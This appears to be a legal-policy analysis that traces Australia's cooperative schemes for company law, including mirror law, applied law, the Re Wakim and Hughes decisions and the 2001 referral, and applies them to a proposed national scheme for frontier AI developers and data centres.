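Clause 1A of the Australian bill leaves the states to regulate some developers, such as a partnership that trains its model in a closed warehouse. Australian governments have worked together to fill gaps like this since 1961, when they began trying to produce a single company law. The present scheme, which dates from 2001, is their fifth design. Two of the earlier designs worked badly, and the High Court stopped or damaged the other two.

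### Identical Acts, 1961 to 1981

Before 1961 each state wrote its own company law, and a company formed in Victoria had to register again in every other state where it did business. In 1961 and 1962 the states passed Companies Acts in nearly the same words, and the Commonwealth did the same for its territories. This technique, in which each parliament separately enacts an agreed text, is called mirror law.

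The weakness of mirror law is that every parliament can amend its own copy. From the late 1960s, a committee led by the judge Sir Richard Eggleston recommended reforms to the uniform Acts, and the parliaments adopted them at different times and with local variations. Companies still had to register in several states and deal with a separate office in each.

A mining boom then exposed the lack of a national regulator. Between September 1969 and February 1970, shares in the nickel explorer Poseidon rose from about 80 cents to $280 before collapsing. A Senate committee investigated the share markets and in 1974 recommended a national body to regulate them. That year only some of the states set up a joint commission to reduce duplicate paperwork, and it left their separate Acts in place.

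### A joint commission, 1981 to 1990

In December 1978 the Commonwealth and the states agreed on the cooperative scheme, which replaced mirror law with applied law. Under applied law, one parliament enacts a text and the others apply it as their own. The Commonwealth passed a Companies Act for the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), where it has full legislative power. Each state then passed a short Act that applied the same text as its Companies Code. When the Commonwealth amended the ACT text, the state codes changed automatically, so they could not diverge as the mirror Acts had.

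The states would not let the Commonwealth change their law at will, so it promised to introduce only amendments approved by a council of ministers, on which each government had one vote. A new National Companies and Securities Commission administered the codes under the council's direction but delegated most of its daily work to the states' existing offices.

This arrangement made it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a senator asked why the Commission had not investigated a company, the Commonwealth minister could reply that he had only one vote on the council. In 1990 the federal Attorney-General complained that no single minister answered to a single parliament for the scheme, and that its administration was fragmented and wasteful. Justice Kirby repeated those criticisms in the High Court case *The Queen v Hughes* (2000), and cited the collapse of several major companies in the 1980s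 to illustrate the scheme's weaknesses. The collapses are weaker evidence than the complaints about accountability, because easy credit and the 1987 share market crash also contributed to them.

### A national Act and the Alice Springs agreement

The Commonwealth tried to replace the cooperative scheme with a national law, the Corporations Act 1989. In the *Incorporation Case*, the High Court confirmed that Parliament could not use the corporations power to create companies, so the Act could not start in that form and the old codes stayed in force.

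The governments could have asked voters to amend the Constitution, or the states could have given the Commonwealth the missing power. Kirby thought the governments did not try a referendum because earlier ones had a poor record. The states were also said to fear that they could not recover a power once surrendered. He mentioned disputes over revenue as another possible reason for their reluctance, since company registration fees were worth a great deal to them.

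Ministers met at Alice Springs on 28 and 29 June 1990 and chose a more elaborate version of applied law. It kept the single text but put federal bodies in charge of it, in five steps:

1. The Commonwealth rewrote the Corporations Act as a law for the ACT, and set out the main rules, called the Corporations Law, in section 82.
2. Each state applied section 82 "as in force for the time being" as its own law, which meant that later Commonwealth amendments applied too.
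3. Each state provided that people should treat an offence against its Corporations Law as if it were a federal offence.
4. Each state handed enforcement to the new Australian Securities Commission and the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP), and barred its own officers from doing the same work.
5. The Commonwealth and the states passed provisions to let the Federal Court hear cases under any state's Corporations Law.

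The federal Attorney-General called the third step a "novel legislative device" for "federalising" state offences. A business in Perth now dealt with one regulator and one prosecutor under one text, as it would have under a national law. But the law that bound it was still Western Australian, and defendants eventually relied on this.

### *Re Wakim*: who may give a federal court its work

The fifth step extended an existing arrangement called cross-vesting. Since July 1988, matching Acts had allowed the main federal, state and territory courts to exercise much of one another's jurisdiction, so a case would not fail because someone had started it in the wrong court. For example, a Federal Court judge could wind up a New South Wales company under New South Wales law.

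People connected with one such company challenged the arrangement in the High Court of Australia in *Gould v Brown* (1998). The six judges split evenly, so a lower court's decision upholding the arrangement stood. By the time the Court heard the question again, three new judges had joined, and Kirby was the only remaining judge who had voted to uphold the arrangement.

The new challenge combined four proceedings, which the Court decided in June 1999 as the High Court of Australia's *Re Wakim; Ex parte McNally* (1999). By six votes to one, according to the Queensland Parliamentary Library's *Jurisdictional Cross-Vesting in the Light of Re Wakim* (1999), the Court held that the states could not give their jurisdiction to federal courts. The majority relied on Chapter III of the Constitution, which deals with the courts:

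- Sections 75 and 76 list nine kinds of dispute that can form part of federal jurisdiction. They include disputes between states and disputes arising under laws made by the Commonwealth Parliament.
- Section 77 lets Parliament give federal courts jurisdiction over those disputes. It also lets Parliament give federal jurisdiction to state courts.
- Nothing in the chapter lets a state give state jurisdiction to a federal court.

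The High Court had held in 1921 that Parliament cannot add to the list. The majority in *Re Wakim* treated the list as complete for all legislatures, including those of the states. The Commonwealth's consent made no difference, because Parliament cannot consent to something that Chapter III excludes. Justice McHugh called cooperative federalism "a political slogan, not a criterion of constitutional validity or power", in a passage quoted by the legal writers McConvill and Smith.

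Kirby dissented. Chapter III does not expressly forbid a state from offering jurisdiction or a federal court from accepting it, and he saw no need to infer a prohibition when both levels of government had agreed. He thought cooperation was one of the Constitution's purposes. In *Hughes* the next year, he accepted that *Re Wakim* was now the law but repeated that the Court should be "the upholder, and not the destroyer, of lawful cooperation" between governments.

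His reading of the Constitution is reasonable, because the text is silent on the point. It also has the practical advantage of letting one court hear a whole dispute. But if a state could add any subject to the list in sections 75 and 76 with Parliament's consent, the list would do little to limit the work of federal courts. A drafter has to follow the majority, whichever argument is better.

The ruling produced odd distinctions. Wakim had sued a bankruptcy trustee's solicitors and barrister for negligence, ordinarily a matter of state law. The Federal Court could still hear his claims because they belonged to the same dispute as a federal bankruptcy claim. It could also hear cases under the ACT's Corporations Law, which the federal Parliament had made. But it could not wind up a company under New South Wales's version of the same text unless the case had a federal element.

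*Re Wakim* also cast doubt on orders that the Federal Court had already made. The states passed Acts to preserve the effect of those orders and to let people move pending cases to the state Supreme Courts. In *Residual Assco Group Limited v Spalvins*, the High Court of Australia upheld a state law that treated a failed Federal Court case as a Supreme Court one. Even so, in *Re Macks; Ex parte Saint* in December 2000, the High Court quashed a Federal Court registrar's June 1995 order to wind up a company. A scheme that gives cases to the wrong court can therefore leave orders open to challenge long after the parties think the case is over.

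### *R v Hughes*: who may prosecute

Defendants meanwhile challenged the fourth step, the transfer of enforcement to federal officers. In *Byrnes v The Queen* (1999) and *Bond v The Queen* (2000), both in the High Court of Australia, they disputed the DPP's power to appeal against sentences under the older companies codes. Alan Bond, a well-known businessman, had pleaded guilty to two charges in Western Australia and received four years in prison in total, according to the AICD's *The Bond case and what next*. The DPP appealed, and the state's appeal court increased the sentence to seven years.

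The High Court restored the shorter sentence because the Commonwealth had authorised the DPP to prosecute these offences but not to appeal, and a state cannot by itself give functions to a Commonwealth officer. Bond left prison in March 2000. Parliament could have avoided this result by wording the authorisation more widely, but the next case raised a problem that better wording could not solve.

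Between 1992 and 1994, Craig Hughes and Noel Bell were involved in an investment scheme in Perth. According to the prosecution, Bell raised $300,000 from Western Australian investors, and the money went to a securities firm in the United States to help finance a purchase of bank bills. The investors had heard that they could double their money in 90 days. They got back only what they had paid in, and not until late 1994.

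The DPP charged both men under the Western Australian Corporations Law, which allowed only a "public corporation" to offer investments of this kind. Hughes asked the court to quash the charges. He argued that Western Australia could not turn its own offences into federal ones, and that the DPP had no power to prosecute state offences.

The High Court of Australia rejected both arguments in May 2000. Six judges gave joint reasons, which can be followed in four steps.

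Western Australia had told people to treat a state offence *as if* it were federal for the purposes of state law, which a state may do. It had not tried to create a Commonwealth offence. The state could also validly apply a text that another parliament could amend. The judges found no rule against this arrangement and rejected Hughes's claim that the state had abdicated its power.

State law alone could not bind the DPP, so Commonwealth law also had to give him the function, and a Commonwealth regulation did so.

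The judges found that the scheme placed a duty on the DPP, rejecting the Commonwealth's argument that its regulation merely consented to his doing state work. Western Australia had barred its own officers from prosecuting, so nobody would have enforced the law if the DPP could decline. When the Commonwealth imposes duties on its officers that can harm people's rights, it needs a head of power to support the law that does so, even if the governments have agreed to the scheme.

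The Commonwealth had power to support this prosecution because the investors' money went to the United States. The charges therefore concerned trade with other countries, which falls within section 51(i), and matters outside Australia, which fall within the external affairs power. The judges read down the provision behind the regulation to cover only state functions on subjects within Commonwealth power, which allowed the prosecution to go ahead.

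Hughes's prosecution survived because the money had gone abroad. If he and Bell had put the $300,000 into a block of flats in Perth, the DPP could not have relied on the Commonwealth's powers over overseas trade or external affairs. The corporations power might not have helped either, because the rule restricted individuals such as Hughes. The Commonwealth argued that the rule benefited corporations by reserving a kind of financial business for them. The Court did not decide that argument, or whether the Commonwealth could rely on its power over banking or on a power to carry out agreements with the states.

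If all those arguments had failed, the DPP could not have prosecuted the men over the flats, and state law would have barred state prosecutors from doing so. The judges expected most offences under the Corporations Law to fall within the corporations power, but defendants could still challenge the exceptions one at a time.

The next day, Treasury's ministerial statement *High Courts Decision in the Queen v Hughes* (2000) said the decision raised "serious doubts" about the DPP's power in a range of other cases and called for urgent legislation. It warned that the decision might also affect regulatory and administrative action, because the national regulator depended on state law for many of its functions.

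Kirby agreed that the prosecution could continue, but he called the legislation "nearly incomprehensible" and doubted whether the people who passed it had known precisely what they were doing. He hoped the governments would find a simpler constitutional basis. He also thought the Court would one day have to reconsider the *Incorporation Case*, which had made the complicated scheme necessary.

The 2003 article *Will the High Court 'Wakim' Chapter II of the Constitution?* examined whether the Court might go further and apply the reasoning in *Re Wakim* to Commonwealth officers, forbidding them to exercise state powers at all. It concluded that the Court might, but that neither the Constitution's text nor earlier decisions required it to. *Hughes* supports that conclusion, because the Court accepted in that case that Parliament may allow Commonwealth officers to take on additional functions.

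### The 2001 referral

Under section 51(xxxvii) of the Constitution, a state parliament can refer a matter to the Commonwealth Parliament, which can then legislate on it for that state. Other states can refer the matter too or adopt the resulting law later. *Drafting Direction No. 4.3* (2012), issued by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Commonwealth bills, links the company law referrals to both court decisions.

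A referral removes both problems because the resulting law is a real Commonwealth law. The DPP prosecutes federal offences under it, and the Federal Court can hear cases under it because matters arising under a law made by Parliament are one of the nine subjects in Chapter III. All six states referred the necessary matters, and the Corporations Act 2001 started on 15 July that year. The territories did not need to refer anything, since Parliament can already legislate for them.

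Each state's referral Act contains two separate grants of power:

- **The text-based reference** let Parliament enact the Corporations Act and an Act for the regulator substantially in the form of bills that the states had already seen. The states knew what they were agreeing to.
- **The amendment reference** lets Parliament change those Acts later. It covers the formation of corporations, corporate regulation, and financial products and services, but only through express amendments, meaning changes to the words of the Acts themselves.

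The requirement for express amendments prevents the Commonwealth from using the referral to pass a separate statute, on AI or anything else. An amendment must also deal with one of the referred subjects. If it doesn't, a court could hold it invalid unless another constitutional power supports it.

The states also wanted to protect some subjects from indirect regulation. In the Council of Australian Governments' *Corporations Agreement 2002* (2002), the Commonwealth promised not to use the referral to regulate industrial relations or the environment. The referring states can add subjects to this list if they all agree. The referral Acts contain a similar limit on laws mainly about industrial relations.

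The industrial relations promise turned out to give little protection, because it applies only to bills that depend on the referral. Three years later the Commonwealth based its Work Choices legislation on its own corporations power, and the High Court upheld it. The conditions a state attaches to a referral do not reduce any power the Commonwealth already has.

The Commonwealth also promised not to use the referral to make individuals or unincorporated bodies adopt a corporate structure, with exceptions for partnerships of more than 20 members and for financial services. An ordinary partnership of five people can therefore still do business without forming a company.

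### Expiry and termination

The referrals were due to expire after five years, in July 2006, unless the states extended them. The states extended them to 2011, 2016 and then 2021, and have had to keep renewing them since. Each state sets its own date, usually through a proclamation by its governor, so a lawyer relying on the scheme should check the current date in all six.

The High Court had already accepted in 1964 that a referral can be temporary, when it upheld Tasmania's referral of power over air transport even though the state's governor could end it by proclamation. The states had feared that they could never recover a power they had referred, and the decision showed that they could. The court did not settle whether a Commonwealth law continues after the supporting referral ends, so the company law scheme deals with that question expressly.

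A state can end both references or only the amendment reference. If all six states end the amendment reference on the same day, the Corporations Act continues in those states with the wording it had on that day. If a state acts alone, it loses its status as a referring state, the Act largely stops applying there as a national law, and the state needs its own company law almost immediately. This difference strongly discourages a state from leaving by itself but gives the states a credible threat if they act together.

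The states also promised to follow a procedure before ending the amendment reference. At least four state ministers must first complain that the Commonwealth has broken its promises about legislation. The Commonwealth then has six months to put things right. If at least four state ministers agree that it has not done so and that the states should withdraw, all six states withdraw on the same day.

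### How the governments vote on amendments

The Corporations Agreement dates from December 2002. Its nine parties are the Commonwealth, the six states and the two mainland territories. The ACT joined in 2005. Their ministers form a council, now called the Legislative and Governance Forum on Corporations. The Commonwealth must consult the council before introducing any bill to amend the national law, but the number of votes required depends on the bill's subject.

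| Decision | Votes required |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resolution | A majority of votes cast, with one vote for each government and no casting vote |
| Amendment on company formation, directors' duties or other core company law | Approval from at least three states or territories, including at least two states |
| Amendment on takeovers, fundraising, financial products or other listed subjects | None, but the Commonwealth must consult |
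| Objection that an amendment in the previous row is for an improper purpose | Four state ministers can force a meeting if they object within 21 days; four states voting against the amendment at the meeting can stop it |
| Change to the Agreement itself | Unanimous |

If the Commonwealth wanted to change directors' duties, support from New South Wales, Victoria and the ACT would be enough, even if the other four states objected. Support from New South Wales and both territories would not be enough, because only one of them is a state. Any five states could therefore block such a change.

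The Commonwealth needs no approval to amend the law on takeovers, but four states can stop an amendment if they consider that its real purpose lies outside company and financial regulation. They don't have to prove this to a court, so this veto is their strongest protection.

These voting rules are political promises. In *South Australia v Commonwealth* (1962), a dispute about railway works, the High Court refused to enforce a promise in an agreement between governments. A court would probably uphold an amendment that was within the referred power even if ministers had skipped the vote. The states' practical remedy is to threaten to withdraw the amendment reference.

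The promises still affect how officials work. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting Direction No. 4.3* (2023) notes that a bill can require notice to the ministers' council even if it changes the effect of company law only indirectly. The duties are lighter for amendments proposed during parliamentary debate, because the Commonwealth government does not control every vote in Parliament.

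The Council of Australian Governments agreement also corrected the weak accountability of the 1980s. The regulator, now the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), answers to the Commonwealth minister and Parliament, and the council of ministers cannot direct it. State ministers can complain about its service in their state and must be consulted about appointments.

In return, the states kept control of many bodies that they create themselves. The national law generally cannot extend its regulation of state statutory authorities, or of corporations created by particular state Acts, unless every government agrees. A national scheme for ordinary companies may therefore not cover a state university or a public hospital service.

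### Four checks for a later scheme

If a Commonwealth regulator will enforce state law, the drafter should identify a Commonwealth power to support each of the regulator's duties. If no power supports a duty, Commonwealth law can permit the regulator to act without requiring it to, and the state should leave its own officers free to act as well. Since *Hughes*, some Commonwealth Acts have included clauses that treat a duty as coming from state law alone wherever the Constitution allows. Those clauses reduce the risk, but a referral of state power avoids the question for matters within its scope.

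Under an applied or mirror law, the safe choice of court is the state's Supreme Court. The drafter can use the Federal Court if the dispute arises under a Commonwealth Act, or if the state claim is part of the same dispute as a federal one. Under a referral, Parliament can choose the Federal Court, the state courts or both. The Corporations Agreement provides for state courts to have jurisdiction too, which helps people who live far from a Federal Court registry or have related claims under state law.

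The schemes differ in who may amend the text. Mirror law lets each parliament decide whether to change its own law, so the texts may come to differ. Applied law keeps the texts identical, but a state may have to apply an amendment it opposed unless it repeals or changes its own Act. A text-based reference without an amendment reference covers only the original text, so the states must refer more power when the law needs changes beyond the Commonwealth's own powers. The company scheme allows continuing amendments but divides them by subject, so that ministers do not have to vote on every change to financial regulation.

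The law should set a notice period for a state that wants to leave and specify what happens to existing licences, investigations and court cases. A party can leave the Corporations Agreement on six months' notice. The agreement then continues among the others, and the Commonwealth must call a meeting within three months to renegotiate it. The replacement scheme in 2001 also had to preserve people's existing rights and liabilities and let pending cases continue. Arguments about the old law still continued. In 2002, according to Queensland Judgments, a defendant in Brisbane asked the Queensland Court of Appeal to quash charges under the state's former Corporations Law on the ground that the Commonwealth DPP had no power to bring them.

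## Choosing a cooperative scheme for AI in Australia

The Commonwealth can regulate most frontier developers without the states. It needs their help with the few developers that clause 1A does not cover. It also needs their help with data centres, because much of the law on land, water and electricity is state law. The governments could use any of the three devices they tried for company law: a referral, applied law or mirror law. A fourth device is matching Acts, in which the Commonwealth legislates as far as its powers allow and state Acts put the same duties on everyone else.

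### When Commonwealth and state laws conflict

Under all four devices, a developer may still be subject to both Commonwealth and state laws. Section 109 of the Constitution makes a state law invalid "to the extent of the inconsistency" with a valid Commonwealth law. The state law stops operating to that extent, but applies again if the Commonwealth repeals its own law.

*Dickson v The Queen* (2010) is an example of direct inconsistency. Victoria had prosecuted a man for conspiring to steal cigarettes held by Customs. The state offence was wider than the Commonwealth one because it did not require anyone to have acted on the agreement. The High Court unanimously held that the state offence could not apply because it punished conduct that the Commonwealth had deliberately chosen not to criminalise.

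A state law also fails if the Commonwealth meant its own law to be the only one on the subject, which lawyers call covering the field. In *Viskauskas v Niland* (1983), the High Court held that the Commonwealth's Racial Discrimination Act left no room for New South Wales's rules on race, although both banned much the same conduct. Parliament then amended its Act to preserve the state rules and tried to make the change retrospective. In *University of Wollongong v Metwally* (1984), the Court held by four to three that Parliament could not preserve the state rules retrospectively, so a student who had won a discrimination complaint under them lost his case.

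An AI Act should avoid this by specifying from the start which state laws continue. Parliament can exclude state laws on any subject within its own power, as the Fair Work Act does with most state employment law. It can also preserve state laws that can operate alongside its own, though no wording will save a state law that directly conflicts. The illustrative bill could do both:

> **1B. State laws.**
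> (a) Parliament intends this Act to exclude a State law so far as that law requires a licence, incident report or evaluation for conduct that this Act subjects to the same kind of duty.
> (b) This Act does not otherwise exclude a State law that can operate alongside it, including a law on planning, water, electricity, crime or compensation.

A Commonwealth licence does not usually replace state approvals. In *Commercial Radio Coffs Harbour v Fuller* (1986), a radio station's Commonwealth licence required it to build a transmitter, but residents objected that the station had no planning consent under state law. The High Court found no inconsistency between the licence and state planning law, because the licence left the station to obtain any state approvals it needed. The Commonwealth Parliament can override state approval requirements if it has the power and uses clear words. For example,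 the Telecommunications Act lets phone companies install some small facilities without state planning approval.

### Referral: security over personal property

Until 2012, a lender who took a car, a crop or a company's stock as security often had to use a different register in each state. The governments agreed in 2008 to replace those registers with a national law. They used the same kind of referral as for company law, with one reference for the agreed text and another for later amendments. New South Wales referred first, in 2009, and the Commonwealth Parliament then passed the agreed bill. Western Australia adopted the Act in 2011, and the national register opened in January 2012. The Act doesn't cover land, and a state can exclude licences it grants from the scheme. An AI referral could exclude data centre approvals in the same way.

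The referral gave the Commonwealth power to amend the law but did not make it act quickly. A 2015 review by the lawyer Bruce Whittaker made 394 recommendations, most of them to simplify the Act, and the government did not publish draft amendments until 2023.

The High Court held in *Graham v Paterson* (1950) that a state can still legislate on a matter it has referred to the Commonwealth. A Commonwealth law overrides the state's law only if the two are inconsistent. A referral therefore does not surrender the state's power, although the states sometimes describe it that way.

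### Applied law: electricity and health practitioners

*Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (Reid, Solia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commonwealth does not have primary jurisdiction over electricity. Five states and the Australian Capital Territory have adopted the National Electricity Law, which is a schedule to a South Australian Act, for their shared market. Once energy ministers agree on an amendment, South Australia's Parliament passes it and it takes effect in the other participating jurisdictions.

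This can be slow. Energy ministers agreed in August 2022 to add emissions reduction to the law's objectives, and South Australia passed the amendment 13 months later. The detailed rules are easier to change because an expert commission can amend them without a vote in any parliament. In July 2026 energy ministers agreed to seek rules that would treat large data centres as market participants and make them secure new renewable generation, according to w.media's *Australian AI data centre framework faces state split over renewable requirements*. Queensland opposed the plan, but the rules could still apply there.

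A state can also depart from the common rules by passing its own laws. A New South Wales bill of August 2026 would make data centres pay for the network infrastructure they need, and Reid and colleagues note that it would let the state depart from the standard national rules on network pricing and access.

The scheme relies partly on the Australian Energy Regulator, a Commonwealth body, for enforcement. The regulator can sue in the Federal Court despite *Re Wakim*, because Chapter III of the Constitution covers disputes to which the Commonwealth is a party. In 2020 the court ordered the owner of a South Australian wind farm to pay $1 million for using turbine settings that the market operator had not approved.

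The Health Practitioner Regulation National Law, which registers doctors, nurses and other practitioners, started in most of Australia in July 2010. Queensland's Parliament enacted the text. State and territory law creates the national agency that administers the scheme, and state tribunals hear the serious disciplinary cases, so the scheme avoids the problems in *Re Wakim* and *R v Hughes*.

The registration rules are largely uniform, but the disciplinary process varies by state. New South Wales kept its own complaints system from the start, and Queensland gave a state ombudsman a leading role in 2014. A similar AI scheme could end up with one national definition of a frontier developer but different officials deciding when to halt a developer's training of a model.

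### Mirror law: workplace safety

In 2008 the governments agreed to pass identical workplace safety laws. They wrote a model Act, which each parliament was to enact by the end of 2011. The Commonwealth, New South Wales, Queensland and both mainland territories began applying it on 1 January 2012. South Australia and Tasmania followed a year later and Western Australia in March 2022, but Victoria kept its own Act.

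Participating states have also changed their copies of the model law. New South Wales now requires businesses to ensure that "digital work systems", including AI, do not put workers' health and safety at risk, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* (2026). An employer may therefore have a duty in New South Wales that it does not have in Queensland.

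Mirror law gives each parliament the most control, and local differences can be useful experiments. But frontier developers release several models a year. If a scheme took a decade to reach Western Australia, they could train many models there in the meantime to avoid it.

### Matching Acts: gene technology

The Gene Technology Act 2000 is the closest precedent for the illustrative bill because it controls research as well as finished products. Nobody may work with a genetically modified organism unless the Act allows it, and riskier work needs a licence from the Gene Technology Regulator. Parliament based the Act on several powers, including its powers over corporations and over interstate and overseas trade.

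The scheme covers everyone else in three steps:

1. The Commonwealth Act binds those it can reach and allows the Regulator to accept functions under state law.
2. Each state passes an Act imposing the same duties on the people the Commonwealth Act misses, such as an unincorporated researcher working within one state.
3. The Regulator administers both sets of laws, so an applicant does not have to work out which one applies before asking for a licence.

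The states share some control, because most of the governments must agree before the Commonwealth appoints a Regulator, and a council of ministers can issue policy principles that the Regulator must follow.

State copies of the gene technology law can fall behind. Queensland enacted its own version in 2001 but replaced it in 2016 with an Act that applies the Commonwealth text directly, as New South Wales already did. The Commonwealth rules were also slow to change. The Regulator began a technical review in 2016, partly because new gene-editing methods had made the definitions unclear, and the revised rules took effect in October 2019. An AI regulator could not wait three years to find out whether a new training method counted towards its threshold.

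The scheme's best-known dispute was about genetically modified canola. In 2003 the Regulator licensed two types for commercial growing after assessing the risks to health and the environment. Most states then banned or restricted the crops to protect their farmers' markets, as the national scheme allowed. New South Wales and Victoria permitted the canola in 2008, and mainland South Australia did so in 2020. Tasmania has extended its ban to 2029.

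An AI scheme could divide decisions in the same way. The national regulator would decide whether a training run was safe, and a state could still refuse the data centre because of its effect on farmland or water. The drafter would need to define the states' grounds for refusal carefully. Otherwise, a state could use a planning decision to reject the regulator's view on safety.

### Comparing the four devices

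| | Referral | Applied law | Mirror law | Matching Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of amendment | Fast if the states also refer the power to amend | Moderate; faster for subordinate rules | Slow | Fast for companies; slower for others if states keep separate copies |
| Uniformity | High among referring states | High at first, with local exceptions later | Low over time | High for companies, variable for others |
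| Enforcement | Commonwealth regulator, prosecutors and courts | Works best with state bodies and courts | Separate state regulators | One regulator, but its state functions need Commonwealth authority |
| Accountability | Mainly to the Commonwealth Parliament | Divided among ministers | To each parliament | Commonwealth minister for most decisions |
| Exit by one state | Hard if the whole law depends on the referral | Possible by repeal, but the state needs a replacement | Easy | Easy, because the Commonwealth Act still covers most developers |

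A small referral is the best choice for the illustrative bill. Unlike the Corporations Act, the bill would need a referral only for the gaps. If a state refused, the bill would still cover almost every current frontier developer, and the state could pass a matching Act to cover the rest.

A small referral may not be worth the effort, because no partnership is known to be training a frontier model and the states might ask for concessions on other subjects in return. But the gap will matter more if training gets cheaper, and developers could exploit it once the rest of the law is in force.

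### Do ministers bypass parliaments?

Ministers usually negotiate a cooperative scheme in private and then tell their parliaments that any change would break the deal. In 1996 representatives of scrutiny committees from parliaments across Australia objected to this in a position paper, *Scrutiny of National Schemes of Legislation*, and asked ministers to publish draft bills before settling them. Western Australia's upper house now sends most bills for such schemes to a committee before voting on them.

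The health practitioner scheme shows how much control a state parliament can lose. Health ministers jointly make the scheme's regulations. A regulation stays in force even in a state whose parliament disallows it, unless it is disallowed in a majority of the participating jurisdictions. In 2022 Queensland's Parliament, which has no upper house, amended the scheme's law to let the regulators issue public warnings about practitioners they were still investigating. The amendment also applied in several states whose own parliaments never voted on it.

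Every parliament chose to join and can legally repeal its Act, as supporters can point out. But a state that left would need its own register of doctors and its own regulator, so the threat of leaving gives a parliament little influence over a single regulation it dislikes.

A referral deals with part of the criticism, because both houses of the Commonwealth Parliament would debate each AI amendment and one minister would answer for the regulator. State parliaments would have no vote on these amendments after the referral, so they should at least see drafts before their ministers approve them.

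### National Cabinet and the objections of Queensland and the Northern Territory

National Cabinet is a meeting of the Prime Minister, the premiers and the chief ministers. It cannot make law, so its decisions depend on the parliaments for legal force. On 26 August 2026 it endorsed minimum national requirements for large data centres. In the communiqué, published by the Prime Minister, the Commonwealth commits to working with the states to develop mandatory standards on energy, water and land use. Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, expect that a data centre will need the usual state approvals and will also have to meet the national standards.

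The governments had already disagreed about how to power data centres. In July most energy ministers backed a requirement for data centres to invest in new renewable generation in the state or territory where they operate. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed it and wanted data centres to be able to use coal and gas, according to InDaily Queensland's *'Heavy-handed': PM's data centre plan faces pushback* (2026). Corrs Chambers Westgarth reports that the Northern Territory called federal plans that would prevent new gas-fired power stations an "overreach".

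Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then accepted what he called a "flexible" approach, and the August agreement did not directly mention renewable energy, according to InDaily Queensland's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026). Two days later the federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, promised standards with "no exceptions and no carve-outs". But he also said a state-owned electricity company could apply to use another source if it claimed that source would be cheaper than renewables.

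Alison Reeve of the Grattan Institute, a think tank, thought the communiqué's wording let every leader claim a win. She doubted that the concession would change much, because new coal and gas power costs more than renewables and 85 per cent of proposed data centres are in Sydney and Melbourne.

Bowen had maintained that the Commonwealth could override unwilling states, but Mansour and colleagues think it is unclear whether it could have. That depends on what "override" means. Most data centre operators are constitutional corporations, so after *Work Choices* Parliament can probably forbid them to run a large data centre without buying renewable power. A Queensland law that merely allowed coal power would not prevent this, since an operator could obey both laws by buying renewables.

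The Commonwealth would find it much harder to make Queensland approve a site or build a power line. Queensland could also rely on *Melbourne Corporation* if the Commonwealth tried to control the state's own power stations. The Northern Territory has no such protection, because section 122 lets the Commonwealth Parliament override territory law, as it did in 1997 when it ended the territory's voluntary euthanasia scheme.

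Section 100 of the Constitution also stops the Commonwealth from using its trade power to restrict the reasonable use of rivers for irrigation or conservation. The High Court has held that section 100 does not limit laws based on other powers, so a drafter should base any water rule for data centres on the corporations power.

Queensland showed its control over approvals on the day of the meeting, when its Parliament passed a bill that stops ministers from declaring certain data centres State strategic projects. *Queensland strategic projects Bill passes, excludes renewables and data centres* (McCredie and Meurling, 2026) reports that the ban also applies to some solar, wind and battery projects.

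### Tiers for data centres and a licence for infrastructure

The September consultation paper proposed three tiers. Mondaq gives the thresholds, which depend on a facility's maximum planned connection to the electricity network:

| Tier | Capacity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 30 megawatts | Outside the standards |
| 2 | 30 to 100 megawatts | Baseline requirements, not yet decided |
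| 3 | Above 100 megawatts, or a portfolio of at least 150 megawatts | Full requirements on energy, water, communities and skills |

The portfolio test stops an operator from avoiding the top tier by splitting a large project. Three 55-megawatt data centres would each fall in tier 2 if counted separately, but together they have 165 megawatts and could face the full requirements. A drafter should also consider facilities that generate their own electricity, because if only the network connection counts, a 120-megawatt data centre that takes half its power from on-site gas turbines might fall in tier 2.

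These thresholds suit grid rules but not rules about dangerous models. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier for Canada, a data centre just under 30 megawatts could run about 20,000 chips and perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The operator would have no duties under the data centre standards, even though its customer had trained a frontier model. The AI bill therefore needs its own threshold based on computation.

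The parliamentary committee's Recommendation 25 would enforce the infrastructure standards through a licence. According to Piper Alderman, the committee wants data centres to supply their own power and suggests considering whether large projects should reserve computing capacity for public-interest uses. The committee has not decided who would need the licence.

The simplest design would be a Commonwealth licence for companies that operate large data centres, which the regulator would grant only after the state had approved the site. This would follow the pattern in the Coffs Harbour radio case and let each government make its own decision. The two governments could still share one application form and set a common deadline, so that the operator would not have to prove the same facts twice.

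The infrastructure licence should be separate from the training licence in clause 2. A data centre may have hundreds of tenants, and revoking its licence to stop one dangerous training run would cut off all of them.

### Separating frontier duties from data centre rules

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a draft bill or said which constitutional powers it will rely on. Albanese promised to introduce draft legislation by the end of the year, but Parliament was expected to rise for the year on 26 November, according to WFTV's *Australia set to pass a digital duty of care law*, an Associated Press report. Andrew Gee's private member's bill, the AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill 2026, has reached Parliament. It would pause new AI data centres until the government adds safeguards, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI Risks and Rewards*.

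The government plans to put the frontier duties and the data centre rules in the same legislation. They need different amounts of help from the states:

| Subject | Who can regulate it | Best device |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties on frontier companies | Commonwealth | Commonwealth Act alone |
| Frontier training by developers that clause 1A misses | Mainly the states | Referral, or matching Acts |
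| Power supply and grid connection | Both, with most existing rules in state law | National standards, with changes to the National Electricity Law |
| Water use and sites | Mainly the states | State approvals that apply national minimum standards |
| Licence to operate a large data centre | Commonwealth, if the operator is a constitutional corporation | Commonwealth licence that depends on state approval |

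State bodies also have practical ways to enforce data centre rules. Mansour and colleagues expect governments to make compliance a condition of connecting to the transmission network. The company that runs the New South Wales network already requires developers to meet several of the proposed standards before connecting them.

The national data centre rules should be a minimum. In July the energy ministers agreed that states could add stricter local requirements, according to PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks*. The Act should expressly preserve those stricter rules, or an operator could argue that the Commonwealth had covered the field. To limit duplication, New South Wales has suggested letting its own requirements lapse once national reforms make them unnecessary (Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper*).

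Two separate Acts would be safer politically. The frontier duties do not depend on where Queensland gets its electricity, so Parliament could pass them while the governments were still arguing about coal. But the federal government might lose a chance to trade concessions on data centres for a referral on frontier training.

### A referral for the illustrative bill

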